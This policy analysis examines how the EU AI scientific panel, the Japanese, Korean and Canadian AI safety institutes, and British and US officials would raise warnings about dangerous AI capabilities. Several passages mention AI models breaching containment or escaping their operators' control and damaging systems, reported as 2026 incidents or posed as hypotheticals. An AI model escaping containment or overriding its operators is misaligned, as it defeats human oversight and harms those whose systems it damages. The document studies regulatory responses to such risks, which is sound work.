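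The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included cyberattacks, measuring training computation and the risks of AI that improves itself. The call also mentioned forecasting AI capabilities, the skill most relevant to a capability jump.

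Each EU country with suitable candidates has one to three members, and up to a fifth of the panel can come from outside the EU and its closest partners. Most members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity.

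While they serve, panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past work for an AI company doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably sensible because former employees know what companies can hide.

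The Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission selects them, appoints the chair on their recommendation and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or secrecy. The panel also relies for administrative support on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to warn. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

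### A worked example

*Article 90* of the Act gives the panel the power to issue an alert. The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*.

Suppose a company releases a model in March. The model is mediocre at hacking, and its training used 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. On 1 June the company adds software that lets the model work on one task for days, and it starts breaking into practice networks it previously could not breach. A panel member who studies cyberattacks notices the change.

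To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The first ground would apply if, for example, the panel could point to hospitals in several countries running software that the model can attack. The second would apply if the model's hacking ability matched that of the most advanced models.

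It would be safer to include the first ground. The articles on designating and evaluating models mention alerts on that ground only.

Members may start preparing an alert at any time without asking the Office. The alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include evidence members gathered themselves, such as results from testing the public version of the model. If at least three members want to question outside experts first, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing would be a poor way to investigate a weakness that attackers could exploit.

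At least 31 of the 60 members must then vote for the alert, so ignoring the email has the same effect as voting against it. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", under which anyone who doesn't object by a deadline normally counts as agreeing. If the panel can use this method for alerts, it could vote much faster.

The panel sends an alert through the Office's secure interface and can correct or withdraw it later, which should make members less afraid of acting on incomplete evidence. The Office has two weeks from receiving a "complete" alert to decide what to do, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If the panel sends an alert on 1 July, the Office asks a question on 14 July, and the panel answers on 21 July, the deadline seems to move from 15 July to 4 August. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this.

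By the deadline, the Office must either close the alert or launch one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, which range from a request for documents to withdrawal of the model. Before launching a measure, it must inform the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on it. Because this model falls below the threshold, the Commission would probably have to designate it before the Office could test it for systemic risk.

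The Office might therefore not decide to investigate until more than two months after the software update. The procedure does not require anyone to tell the hospitals or a health minister in the meantime.

### Who must do what

Article 90 provides that the panel "may" issue an alert, which makes this a power to warn, but it is arguably a duty. Article 68 states that the panel "shall advise and support" the Office, in particular by alerting it to possible systemic risks. *Recital 163* (European Commission edition) adds that alerts "should" follow when the panel has reason to suspect either kind of problem. The Commission's press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), states that the panel "will also alert the AI Office of emerging risks".

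The argument for a duty to alert probably fails. Article 68 refers to alerts "in accordance with Article 90", which uses the word "may", and the recital and the press release aren't binding. If 31 members agreed that a model was dangerous but decided not to send an alert, it would be hard to argue that they had broken the law.

The scientists may choose not to raise an alert, and the Commission "may" use its powers after one, but the 2025 regulation requires the Office to evaluate the alert and reach a decision. ICD 191, the American intelligence directive, does the reverse by requiring the agency to warn but letting the recipient ignore the warning.

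The Office can, however, close an alert without giving reasons, although the same regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for information. The European Systemic Risk Board's "act or explain" rule for recommendations is stricter.

The panel sends its alert to the AI Office. The Act treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so legally the Commission as a whole receives the alert, but no rule requires officials to show it to a commissioner.

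National governments may hear of an alert through the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, according to the law firm CMS. Under Article 66, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*, the Board gives the Commission opinions on qualified alerts and receives member states' opinions on them, which it can do only if it knows about the alerts. But Article 90 and the 2025 regulation expressly require the Office to inform the Board only when it plans or takes measures, and neither specifies how much it must disclose. A minister might learn very little about what the model can do from a notice that the Office is about to demand documents from a company, and the representative would first have to pass that notice on.

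The experts can't easily bypass the Office either. They must not disclose confidential information they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do. If the Office closed an alert that relied on a company's secret test results, the experts couldn't take those results to a minister or a newspaper.

### What the panel can see before release

The panel member in the worked example could test a public product, but outsiders usually have nothing to test before release. A provider that expects to cross the training threshold must notify the Commission, but neither the Act's article on notification nor the 2025 regulation requires anyone to tell the panel.

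Members could still estimate a planned model's size from public information about chips and data centres. The second ground is therefore more realistic before release, because it can rest on the amount of training computation alone. Such an alert could expose a provider that had failed to notify, but it would reveal little about what the model can do. Some members might see unreleased models through their jobs, but confidentiality agreements would probably stop them from using what they learned.

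The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a provider. To make the request, the member leading the task (the rapporteur) needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The request must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs. The Office has two weeks after receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Even if the Office decides that it is, the Commission "may" ask the provider but doesn't have to.

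This procedure has two weaknesses. First, only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can make a request. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have a rapporteur, so they could need the Office's cooperation to make a request. Second, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task (normally two) may see the evidence the provider sends. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would therefore come from members who had not seen that evidence.

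Members also have limited time because most have other jobs. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel could still add a lot of expertise to the Office's small safety staff.

Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" without requiring the model to be on the market. The panel could therefore argue that it may send an alert about an unreleased model. A company could then invoke the Act's research exemption to dispute the Commission's power to act on the alert.

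The panel may be unable to raise an alert about highly specialised models, even after their release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biology model that might make it easier to develop biological weapons. It concludes that the Commission doesn't seem able to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the current rules, partly because the Commission reads the Act narrowly in its guidelines. If ESM3 isn't a general-purpose model at all, neither ground for an alert applies to it.

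The panel is therefore much better placed to notice and warn of a danger in a released model than in an unreleased one. The Office could help by briefing members on what providers tell it, as far as confidentiality allows, but it has no duty to do so.

### No known alert so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work in November don't mention one. The panel could still have issued an alert that wasn't made public, because the 2025 regulation doesn't name alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", which might include an alert, but it can withhold confidential business information and anything that concerns the EU's strategic interests.

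The panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen on 9 October, after the summer's OpenAI and Anthropic breaches. The agenda covered loss of control, self-improving AI and the difficulty of monitoring new models. Virkkunen said that day that Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported.

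Panel members then contributed questions to the information requests that the Office sent the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. An alert would have added little by then, because the breaches were public and the Office was already asking questions.

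In November, Ó hÉigeartaigh also presented the panel's role to the AI Board. At the same meeting, the Board reviewed recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). National officials can therefore hear about rapid progress without a formal alert, though a scheduled meeting could come too late for an urgent warning.

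### Early warning or a trigger for investigations

The alert power is arguably an early-warning system because the panel has to prove so little to use it. The panel can act on suspicion, before any harm has occurred, and on models below the training threshold. Members don't need a minister's permission or a company's consent. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) presents alerts as an important part of enforcing the Act. It appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

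Alerts serve enforcement, which is a different purpose from preparing a government for danger. Under Recital 163, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Every alert must include a contact at the provider, but it need not set out who is at risk or what they should do. The measures that can follow all target the provider. They might fix one model, but they wouldn't repair a hospital's computers or prepare the police for similar models from other developers.

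The first ground has the same limitation because it concerns the risk from "a" model. If the panel concluded that hacking abilities were improving quickly across the industry, it would have to tie that finding to a particular model or give it to the Office as ordinary advice. A capability jump may well show up in several companies' models within months, and ministers would need to hear about the trend.

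The second view is therefore closer to the text. Qualified alerts can give a regulator early notice that a model needs investigating, and the Office must at least consider them. A quick investigation may also protect the public. A meeting like the one Virkkunen held in October is probably more useful to a minister who wants to know what AI will soon be able to do, but neither Article 90 nor the 2025 regulation requires such meetings.

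## The remits of the Japanese, Korean and Canadian institutes

The institutes that Japan, South Korea and Canada founded in 2024 have nothing like the legal procedure that the EU's scientists have for raising an alarm. They mainly do research and give guidance, and none of the three countries is home to a company that builds the most capable models. South Korea is the most useful case for anyone drafting a duty to warn because its institute, unlike AISI and CAISI, has its own article in a statute, though that article does not require it to warn anyone.

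### Japan: a centre for evaluation methods

Japan's government launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that works on cyber security and digital skills. The institute was to "examine the evaluation methods for AI safety", according to the economy ministry's notice, which appears in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. Its tasks were to study standards for safety evaluations, work out how to conduct them, and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. Its first function was to study how advanced models should be tested, while AISI's was to test them.

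The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) set out the institute's objectives a few months later. The institute "supports public and private sector efforts" and wants everyone who develops or uses AI to be properly aware of the risks. This is a sensible aim for a body that writes guidance, and in September 2024 the institute published one guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red-teaming them. But the objectives don't mention sending an urgent message to one minister, which is very different from raising general awareness.

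In February 2025 the institute also published *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), which covers the institute's work, international meetings and the government's guidelines for business. Like AISI's annual reviews, it provides useful background but comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in 2025, more than a year after the institute opened. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), does not mention the institute. The Act's main purpose is to promote AI, and the government's one-page summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, states the aim as making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

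Article 16 comes closest to a rule about danger. Under it, the national government "is to" do four things:

- collect information on trends in AI research and use, in Japan and abroad
- analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests
- consider measures in response
- give guidance, advice and information to research bodies, companies and others.

The first task could cover a capability jump, since a sudden rise in what foreign models can do is a trend in research. But the task is general, and no specific event obliges an official to act. The second has a clearer trigger, which is harm that has already happened. Officials would have to analyse a case in which criminals used cloned voices to rob pensioners, but not a new model that could find thousands of flaws in hospital software if nobody had yet used it to do so.

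Article 16 also directs information the wrong way for a duty to warn, from the government to companies and researchers. It names no official who must inform the Prime Minister. The duty belongs to "the national government" as a whole, so it would be hard to identify who had failed to fulfil it.

The AI Act's wording is also softer than the "must" in Japan's weather law. The Act mostly uses "is to" for the government's tasks and "must" for a few other provisions, such as one requiring businesses to cooperate with government measures. Even that requirement has little force, because the Act contains no penalties.

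Article 25 offers a more promising route to ministers. The Act created an AI strategic headquarters, made up of the Prime Minister, who chairs it, and all the other ministers. The headquarters may ask the head of any incorporated administrative agency to submit materials, give opinions and explain them. The IPA is such an agency, so the cabinet can ask it what the institute has found. The headquarters can also ask anyone else, including an AI company, to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary".

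The weakness of this power to ask is that ministers have to know when to use it. Unlike the Bank of England, the institute doesn't have to speak unless asked. The AI Act also doesn't place a duty on the institute's director like that of the head of Japan's weather agency, who must report an earthquake risk to the Prime Minister.

Article 18 requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first one in December 2025, and it provided for roughly doubling the institute's staff and later expanding towards the size of Britain's institute. With more evaluators, the institute could do more of its own testing and would probably have more to report. But hiring more staff wouldn't establish which findings they must report, or to whom. The Act requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends, and that review would be a good time to add such a rule.

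### South Korea: a statute that permits an institute

South Korea decided in October 2024 to put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that the science ministry gave the institute a broad subject, the risks from AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control, and that the institute signed cooperation agreements with 24 companies, universities and research bodies.

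The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute existed before the Act. Article 12 gave the institute a legal basis. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of contents (KLRI, 2026) titles that article "AI Safety Institute".

Under Article 12 the science minister "may establish" the institute, according to a summary of the Act by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025). The summary lists six tasks:

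1. define and analyse risks to AI safety
2. do research on safety policy
3. study standards and methods for assessing safety
4. do research on safety technology and standardisation
5. cooperate with other countries
6. support the safe operation of AI systems.

The first task would produce the information needed for a warning, but none of the six requires the institute to give one. The article also makes the institute less permanent than a statutory basis suggests. A minister who "may" establish an institute can presumably also decide not to have one, without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act.

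In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF urged the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute could test models already in use, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings. ITIF argued that oversight should be based on how systems perform in the real world. The amendment would make the institute much better able to detect dangers, but it would not require the institute to alert a minister.

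The institute describes its work more ambitiously than the Act does. Its *AI Safety Policy* page lists "national security risk response", which includes collecting information on AI risks at home and abroad, assessing how AI exposes weaknesses in national infrastructure, and developing countermeasures. Few institutes have a task so close to early warning, and the infrastructure work covers risks that AISI's model tests do not. The institute also commits to creating and sharing information on models' capabilities and on safety incidents, but the page isn't legally binding and doesn't specify who receives the information or how quickly.

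On the same page, the institute offers companies advice on foreign regulations and international certification. This may help it win their trust and hear about problems early, but it could also make staff slower to report a company they have been advising.

### What Korea's largest developers must report

The Act's firmest reporting duties are in Article 32, and they fall on developers. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer, explains them in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. A model comes under the rules if it meets three conditions:

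- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total
- it represents the state of the art
- it could have a widespread and significant impact on life, safety or basic rights.

The Korean threshold matches President Biden's of 2023 and is ten times the EU's, so the 400-billion-parameter model that crossed the EU's threshold would reach about a third of Korea's. The Korean rule also differs because a company can't decide whether it applies just by counting operations. The other two conditions require judgement, which is left to the company at first.

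Developers of such models must have a programme for finding and reducing risks, and must update its assessments every quarter. They must also monitor for safety incidents and early signs of them. They report to the science ministry on three timetables.

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. On 1 April it concludes that the model meets all three conditions, and on 15 April it releases the model in Korea. It has three months after reaching that conclusion to submit its safety documents, so the ministry might not receive them until 1 July, eleven weeks after the release.

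At noon on 10 May the company learns that the model has escaped its operators' control and damaged a customer's systems. This is a safety incident, so the company must notify the ministry by noon the next day. It must also report on its initial response within seven days and on the resolution within 15 days.

On 1 August the company's researchers discover that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has tried to use it this way. Developers must make a further submission within one month of discovering a new risk, so the company's submission is due by 1 September.

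The last rule is the closest any of the three countries comes to a duty to warn of a capability jump. It applies before anyone has suffered harm, and it specifies a recipient and a time limit. Its weakness is that the ministry hears within a day about damage that has already occurred, but may wait a month to hear about a discovery that could give it time to prepare. A drafter who borrowed the Korean scheme would do well to shorten the one-month limit.

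The incident deadline is better designed than the three-month deadline, because it runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The three-month deadline runs only from when the company has decided, which is the same flaw as in the international health rules.

A developer might also dispute how binding these deadlines are. Eichen draws on both the presidential decree under the Act and the ministry's guidelines, but he doesn't say which source sets each deadline. Companies can treat the guidelines as interpretation, so the 24-hour rule could be only official advice. The Act also may not cover models that a company never releases, because it defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that it provides nothing.

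The penalties are light. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can investigate a company that breaks Article 32 and order it to correct the violation, and the company risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) only if it ignores the order. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover. The science ministry is also postponing most investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. A company that did not disclose a dangerous ability during 2026 would therefore have faced little legal risk unless somebody was hurt.

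### Did the statute bring a duty to warn?

The Act gave companies a duty to warn, though a slow and weakly enforced one, and gave the institute none. Developers report to the minister, and the institute separately does research. The published summaries of the Act mention no requirement for the ministry to show a developer's documents to the institute, or for the institute to tell the minister what it makes of them. The minister has overall responsibility for the institute, so officials can easily choose to connect the reporting and the research.

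An evaluator who thought the minister was ignoring a danger would have few other options. People who disclose secrets they learned while performing duties under the Act can go to prison for up to three years, according to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. If this penalty covers the institute's staff, as seems likely, the lack of a formal route to the minister is more serious.

The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 31 December 2025, and the government amended the decree in July 2026. The changes DLA Piper describes include a new name for the presidential AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes at universities and companies. The safety institute has kept its name, and none of these changes gives it a new task.

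The Korean institute has also stayed small. In *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), the business daily Edaily counted six people doing technical evaluations there in September 2026, against 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. It also reported that the institute had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. Six people can't test every major release, let alone test each one for hacking, biology and loss of control. Even if the Assembly gave the institute a strict duty to warn, the duty would cover only what those six had examined.

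Korean funding for AI safety is growing, but far more slowly than funding for AI itself. Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the science ministry. The ministry's plan for 2027 gives 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust and 6.1 trillion won to models, computing and data. The safety and trust heading covers deepfakes and ethics as well as model evaluation.

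| | AI safety and trust | Models, computing and data |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 2027 | 27.4 billion won | 6,149 billion won |
| Share of the ministry's AI budget | 0.3% | 65.2% |
| Increase on 2026 | 36% | 116% |

The ratio between the two was 36 to 1 in 2024 and would be 224 to 1 in 2027. This ratio can mislead, since evaluating a model costs much less than training one, and a single purchase of graphics chips accounts for more than half of the larger sum. The number of evaluators, six, is better evidence that the institute is short of resources.

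Lee, a member of the governing party, pressed the minister on the gap at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's report of the hearing, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). These could include more staff or a new task for the institute. By comparison, a rule on what the institute must tell the minister would cost almost nothing.

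### Canada: two research streams and no statute

The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is about a twelfth of AISI's budget. The institute is part of the federal industry department and has no statute. Its stated purpose is to improve understanding of the risks from advanced AI and help develop ways to reduce them.

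The Canadian institute divides its research into two streams. In the first, the National Research Council, the federal research agency, carries out government-directed projects on official priorities such as cyber security. In the second, CIFAR, an independent research organisation based in Toronto, chooses and funds projects by academics, including one in 2025 on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence.

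The two streams would handle an alarming result differently. Researchers at the National Research Council work for the government on questions it has set, so they have an obvious way to report a finding about cyberattacks to officials, although no published rule requires it. A professor with a CIFAR grant answers to a university and usually wants to publish. If the professor's team found that a widely used model could take over industrial control systems, the institute's remit would allow them either to phone a contact in Ottawa the same afternoon or to submit a paper to a conference and wait four months for the reviews.

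Ministers could stop AISI from publishing a finding, but they can't easily suppress one made by an independent academic. Canada also has an unusually strong group of AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Each grant could require researchers to report specified dangers at once, much as funders already require them to report serious harm in medical trials. This would add the missing duty to report while preserving most of the researchers' independence.

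### The Canadian bill that nearly required warnings

Canada came closer to a duty to warn in a bill that predates the institute. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if the system's use caused material harm or was likely to cause it.

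The words about likely harm would have required a warning before any harm occurred. The EU's rule on serious incidents has no such wording. The bill would also have let the minister publish information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, if publication was essential to prevent the harm. The other Canadian rules include no such power to warn the public.

Both provisions had limits. The company would have decided whether harm was likely, and the notification requirement concerned a system's use, so it might not have applied to a model still in the laboratory. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ends all unfinished bills. This left the institute, then two months old, without a law that might have given it information.

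The next prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. The following month, Solomon said the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He meant public debate about the dangers of AI more than official alerts, but the remark didn't suggest that a duty to warn was coming. In the autumn he set up a task force to help prepare a new national AI strategy, with safety and public trust among its themes, but the strategy's publication slipped into 2026. A strategy can change the institute's tasks or budget without a vote in Parliament, so officials relying on the 2024 remit should check that it is still current.

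### The six questions for all three

| Question | Japan | South Korea | Canada, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding text? | The AI Promotion Act, which omits the institute | The AI Basic Act, Article 12 | None |
| "Must" or "may"? | The government "is to" study harmful cases; ministers "may" ask the IPA for information | The minister "may" establish the institute | Neither |
| What triggers a warning? | Nothing | Nothing for the institute; incidents and new risks for large developers | Nothing |
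| Who receives it? | Nobody named | Nobody named for the institute; the science ministry for developers | Nobody named |
| By when? | No deadline | None for the institute; 24 hours to one month for developers | No deadline |
| What must the recipient do next? | Nothing | Nothing; the minister may investigate a developer | Nothing |

The Korean column is fuller than the others only because it includes duties on developers. The answers for the institutes themselves are nearly the same, whether or not a statute mentions them.

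### What research and guidance leave undone

A research institute can discover that models have become dangerous, and a guidance body can teach companies how to discover it. But none of the three remits makes anyone responsible for the steps needed between a discovery and a minister's decision, which are judging whether the result changes the country's risks, telling the minister, and checking that something is done.

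A Japanese company following the institute's red-teaming guide might find that its customer service system will explain how to disable a factory's safety equipment. The company would probably repair the system, but the guide is voluntary and the company has no legal duty to tell the institute. The flaw may lie in the underlying American model, which hundreds of other Japanese companies also use. Each company could fix its own product without anyone noticing the national problem, which could be detected if they all reported to one agency.

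A two-year research project may produce a better method of measuring danger, which every institute needs, but it is too slow for monitoring models that companies release every few weeks. Continuous monitoring is also repetitive work that doesn't attract academics or their funders. AISI does both research and monitoring because it has a large staff.

The narrower role is defensible as long as the countries that test frontier models share what they learn. Britain and the United States already run these tests, and a third or fourth team repeating them would add little. Japan can contribute more through good guidance for its manufacturers, and Canada through its academics.

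### Depending on allies

The most capable models come from American companies, and some of the next best from Chinese ones. When American developers show a model to a government before release, they usually show it to CAISI or AISI. Japanese, Korean and Canadian officials may therefore learn of a new capability only after their own citizens can use it, unless an ally tells them earlier.

No law requires an ally to warn these countries about AI dangers. The UK's AISI has a general task of informing "allied governments", but nothing specifies when it must do so. President Trump's order of June 2026 doesn't mention foreign governments. ICD 191, the US intelligence directive on the duty to warn, covers foreigners, but only for threats of violence or kidnapping. A treaty requires governments to report dangerous disease outbreaks, but there is no such treaty for AI.

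Relying on Britain carries a further risk, because Britain depends on American companies too. When AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days because of a White House request, any government relying on AISI for early news of those models would have lost that source, possibly without knowing.

The three countries differ in their access to information about American AI. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and so may learn of classified American results that Japan and South Korea would have to obtain through other arrangements. South Korea's Basic Act covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and the larger ones, such as those with a million daily users there, must appoint a representative in the country, as Eichen explains. The Korean minister can therefore demand safety documents from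 an American developer without asking the American government, a legal route that Canada lacks. But the deadline is three months, so the documents may arrive long after a phone call from an ally would have.

South Korea is also trying to stop depending on foreign models. Its draft 2027 budget includes 5.6 trillion won for top-tier AI models and technology, with 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, according to Seo (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Korean critics doubt that the existing programme, which at first spread its resources across several companies, can keep up with the world's leaders. If the new effort succeeds, the first signs of a capability jump could appear in a Korean laboratory, and other governments might depend on South Korea for a warning.

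Even a prompt warning from an ally leaves work that only the receiving country can do. American evaluators can report that a model breaks into a certain kind of hospital software, but they won't know which hospitals in Osaka or Busan run it, or who can repair it over a weekend. This is why the Korean institute's work on weaknesses in national infrastructure is valuable, and Japan's IPA has long experience of handling reports of software flaws. Someone in each institute also has to take the warning to a minister. None of the three countries appears to have a rule that staff must pass on any serious warning from a partner within a day, though such a rule would need no evaluators, computing power or agreed measure of danger.

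## Whom each institute reports to

When an evaluator finds something alarming, the finding usually goes to the head of the institute and then to more senior officials before it reaches a minister. Any of these officials can delay it, shorten it or stop it. Without a duty to warn, the minister hears about it only if all of them choose to pass it on.

Each reporting line runs from the head of the institute to that person's manager, and so on up to a minister. Statutes, press releases and appointment notices document some of the links. Others are inferred from how government departments usually work and may not exist. The counts below cover the posts between the evaluators and the minister, from the head of the institute up. They leave out team leaders, so the real number is usually higher.

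### Britain: several routes to the Prime Minister

In Britain, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. When the Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, Hogarth stayed on as chair, but the institute was now a directorate of the science department. A finding would normally have gone through AISI's director, a director general and the department's top official before it reached the technology secretary. Jade Leung could have taken one directly to the Prime Minister, because she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

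Leung left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course", but didn't promise that the adviser would also work at AISI.

AISI now reports through the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Andy Burnham created in July. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, leads the Office, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. AISI and the new AI Taskforce are both part of it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce reports to Romeo and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a director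 general, runs the Taskforce.

The announcements don't specify whether AISI's two directors report to Ilott. They probably do, because directors usually report to a director general. If so, a finding passes through the directors and then Ilott before it reaches Narayan, the last person before the Prime Minister. Narayan also works for the business department. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Narayan has lost the advantage of having a single department behind him.

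AISI's directors can also report directly to Burnham, as they did when they wrote to him on 29 November. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had previously advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street. No rule requires the directors to report to Burnham directly.

AISI could also report a finding about hacking through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. AISI has had close personal ties to GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the AI Security Institute. The finding would pass through AISI, the NCSC and GCHQ before reaching a minister. This longer route could still be worthwhile, because the NCSC can alert hospitals and power companies itself. But the culture department is now responsible for cyber security policy, according to SC Media UK's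 *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, so another minister might also need to know.

### The Cabinet Committee and the Joint Intelligence Committee

On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Cabinet committees can take decisions that bind the whole government, so after a single meeting this one could tell the health and energy departments to act on a finding. The announcement doesn't list the committee's members, set a timetable or give AISI a seat, and nobody has a duty to bring the committee a warning.

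The Cabinet Office already has a committee that warns ministers about other threats, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. It assesses secret and public information for the Prime Minister and other ministers. Its terms of reference require it to monitor threats to British interests and give early warning of them, and they cover scientific and technical matters as well as defence and terrorism. The chair must ensure that the committee performs its warning role effectively, and members must alert their ministers to assessments that seem to call for action.

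This still falls short of a full duty to warn, because the terms of reference aren't a statute, set no deadline, and let the committee judge for itself what counts as a threat. But they make the chair responsible for warning, so an inquiry into a missed threat could begin by questioning the chair, whereas AISI's remit gives nobody that responsibility. A sudden advance at an American AI company could arguably fall within the JIC's terms, though it is unclear from public documents whether the committee regularly sees AISI's results.

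Two inquiries into the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) have addressed where in government a warning body should sit. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the committee had not produced a full assessment of the threat since the previous July. The Franks inquiry found the assessment machinery "too passive". It recommended that the Prime Minister choose the chair, who had until then been a Foreign Office official, and that the chair work in the Cabinet Office. In 2004, after the JIC's judgements on Iraqi weapons had proved wrong, the Butler review called for a chair who was "demonstrably beyond influence" and so probably in their last job. AISI has so far gained the closeness to the Prime Minister that Franks recommended for the chair, but not the independence that Butler called for.

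### The United States: Commerce, the White House and the NSA

Formally, a finding at CAISI goes to the centre's director, then to the director of NIST, then to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The centre stayed in NIST when Lutnick renamed it in 2025, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The head of NIST is currently also CAISI's acting director, so the centre reports to Lutnick through only one official. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The vacancy shortens the reporting line but doesn't necessarily make reporting faster, because the acting director also runs the rest of NIST.

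The White House has been building a second reporting line for the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to a Commerce official cited by Reuters. If three of CAISI's senior officials move to the White House as planned, a finding could reach the President through two posts without going through Lutnick's office. The evidence for this line comes from unnamed officials, so it is less well documented than the one through Commerce. A second line gives a warning another chance to get through, but officials on each line may assume that those on the other have already passed it on.

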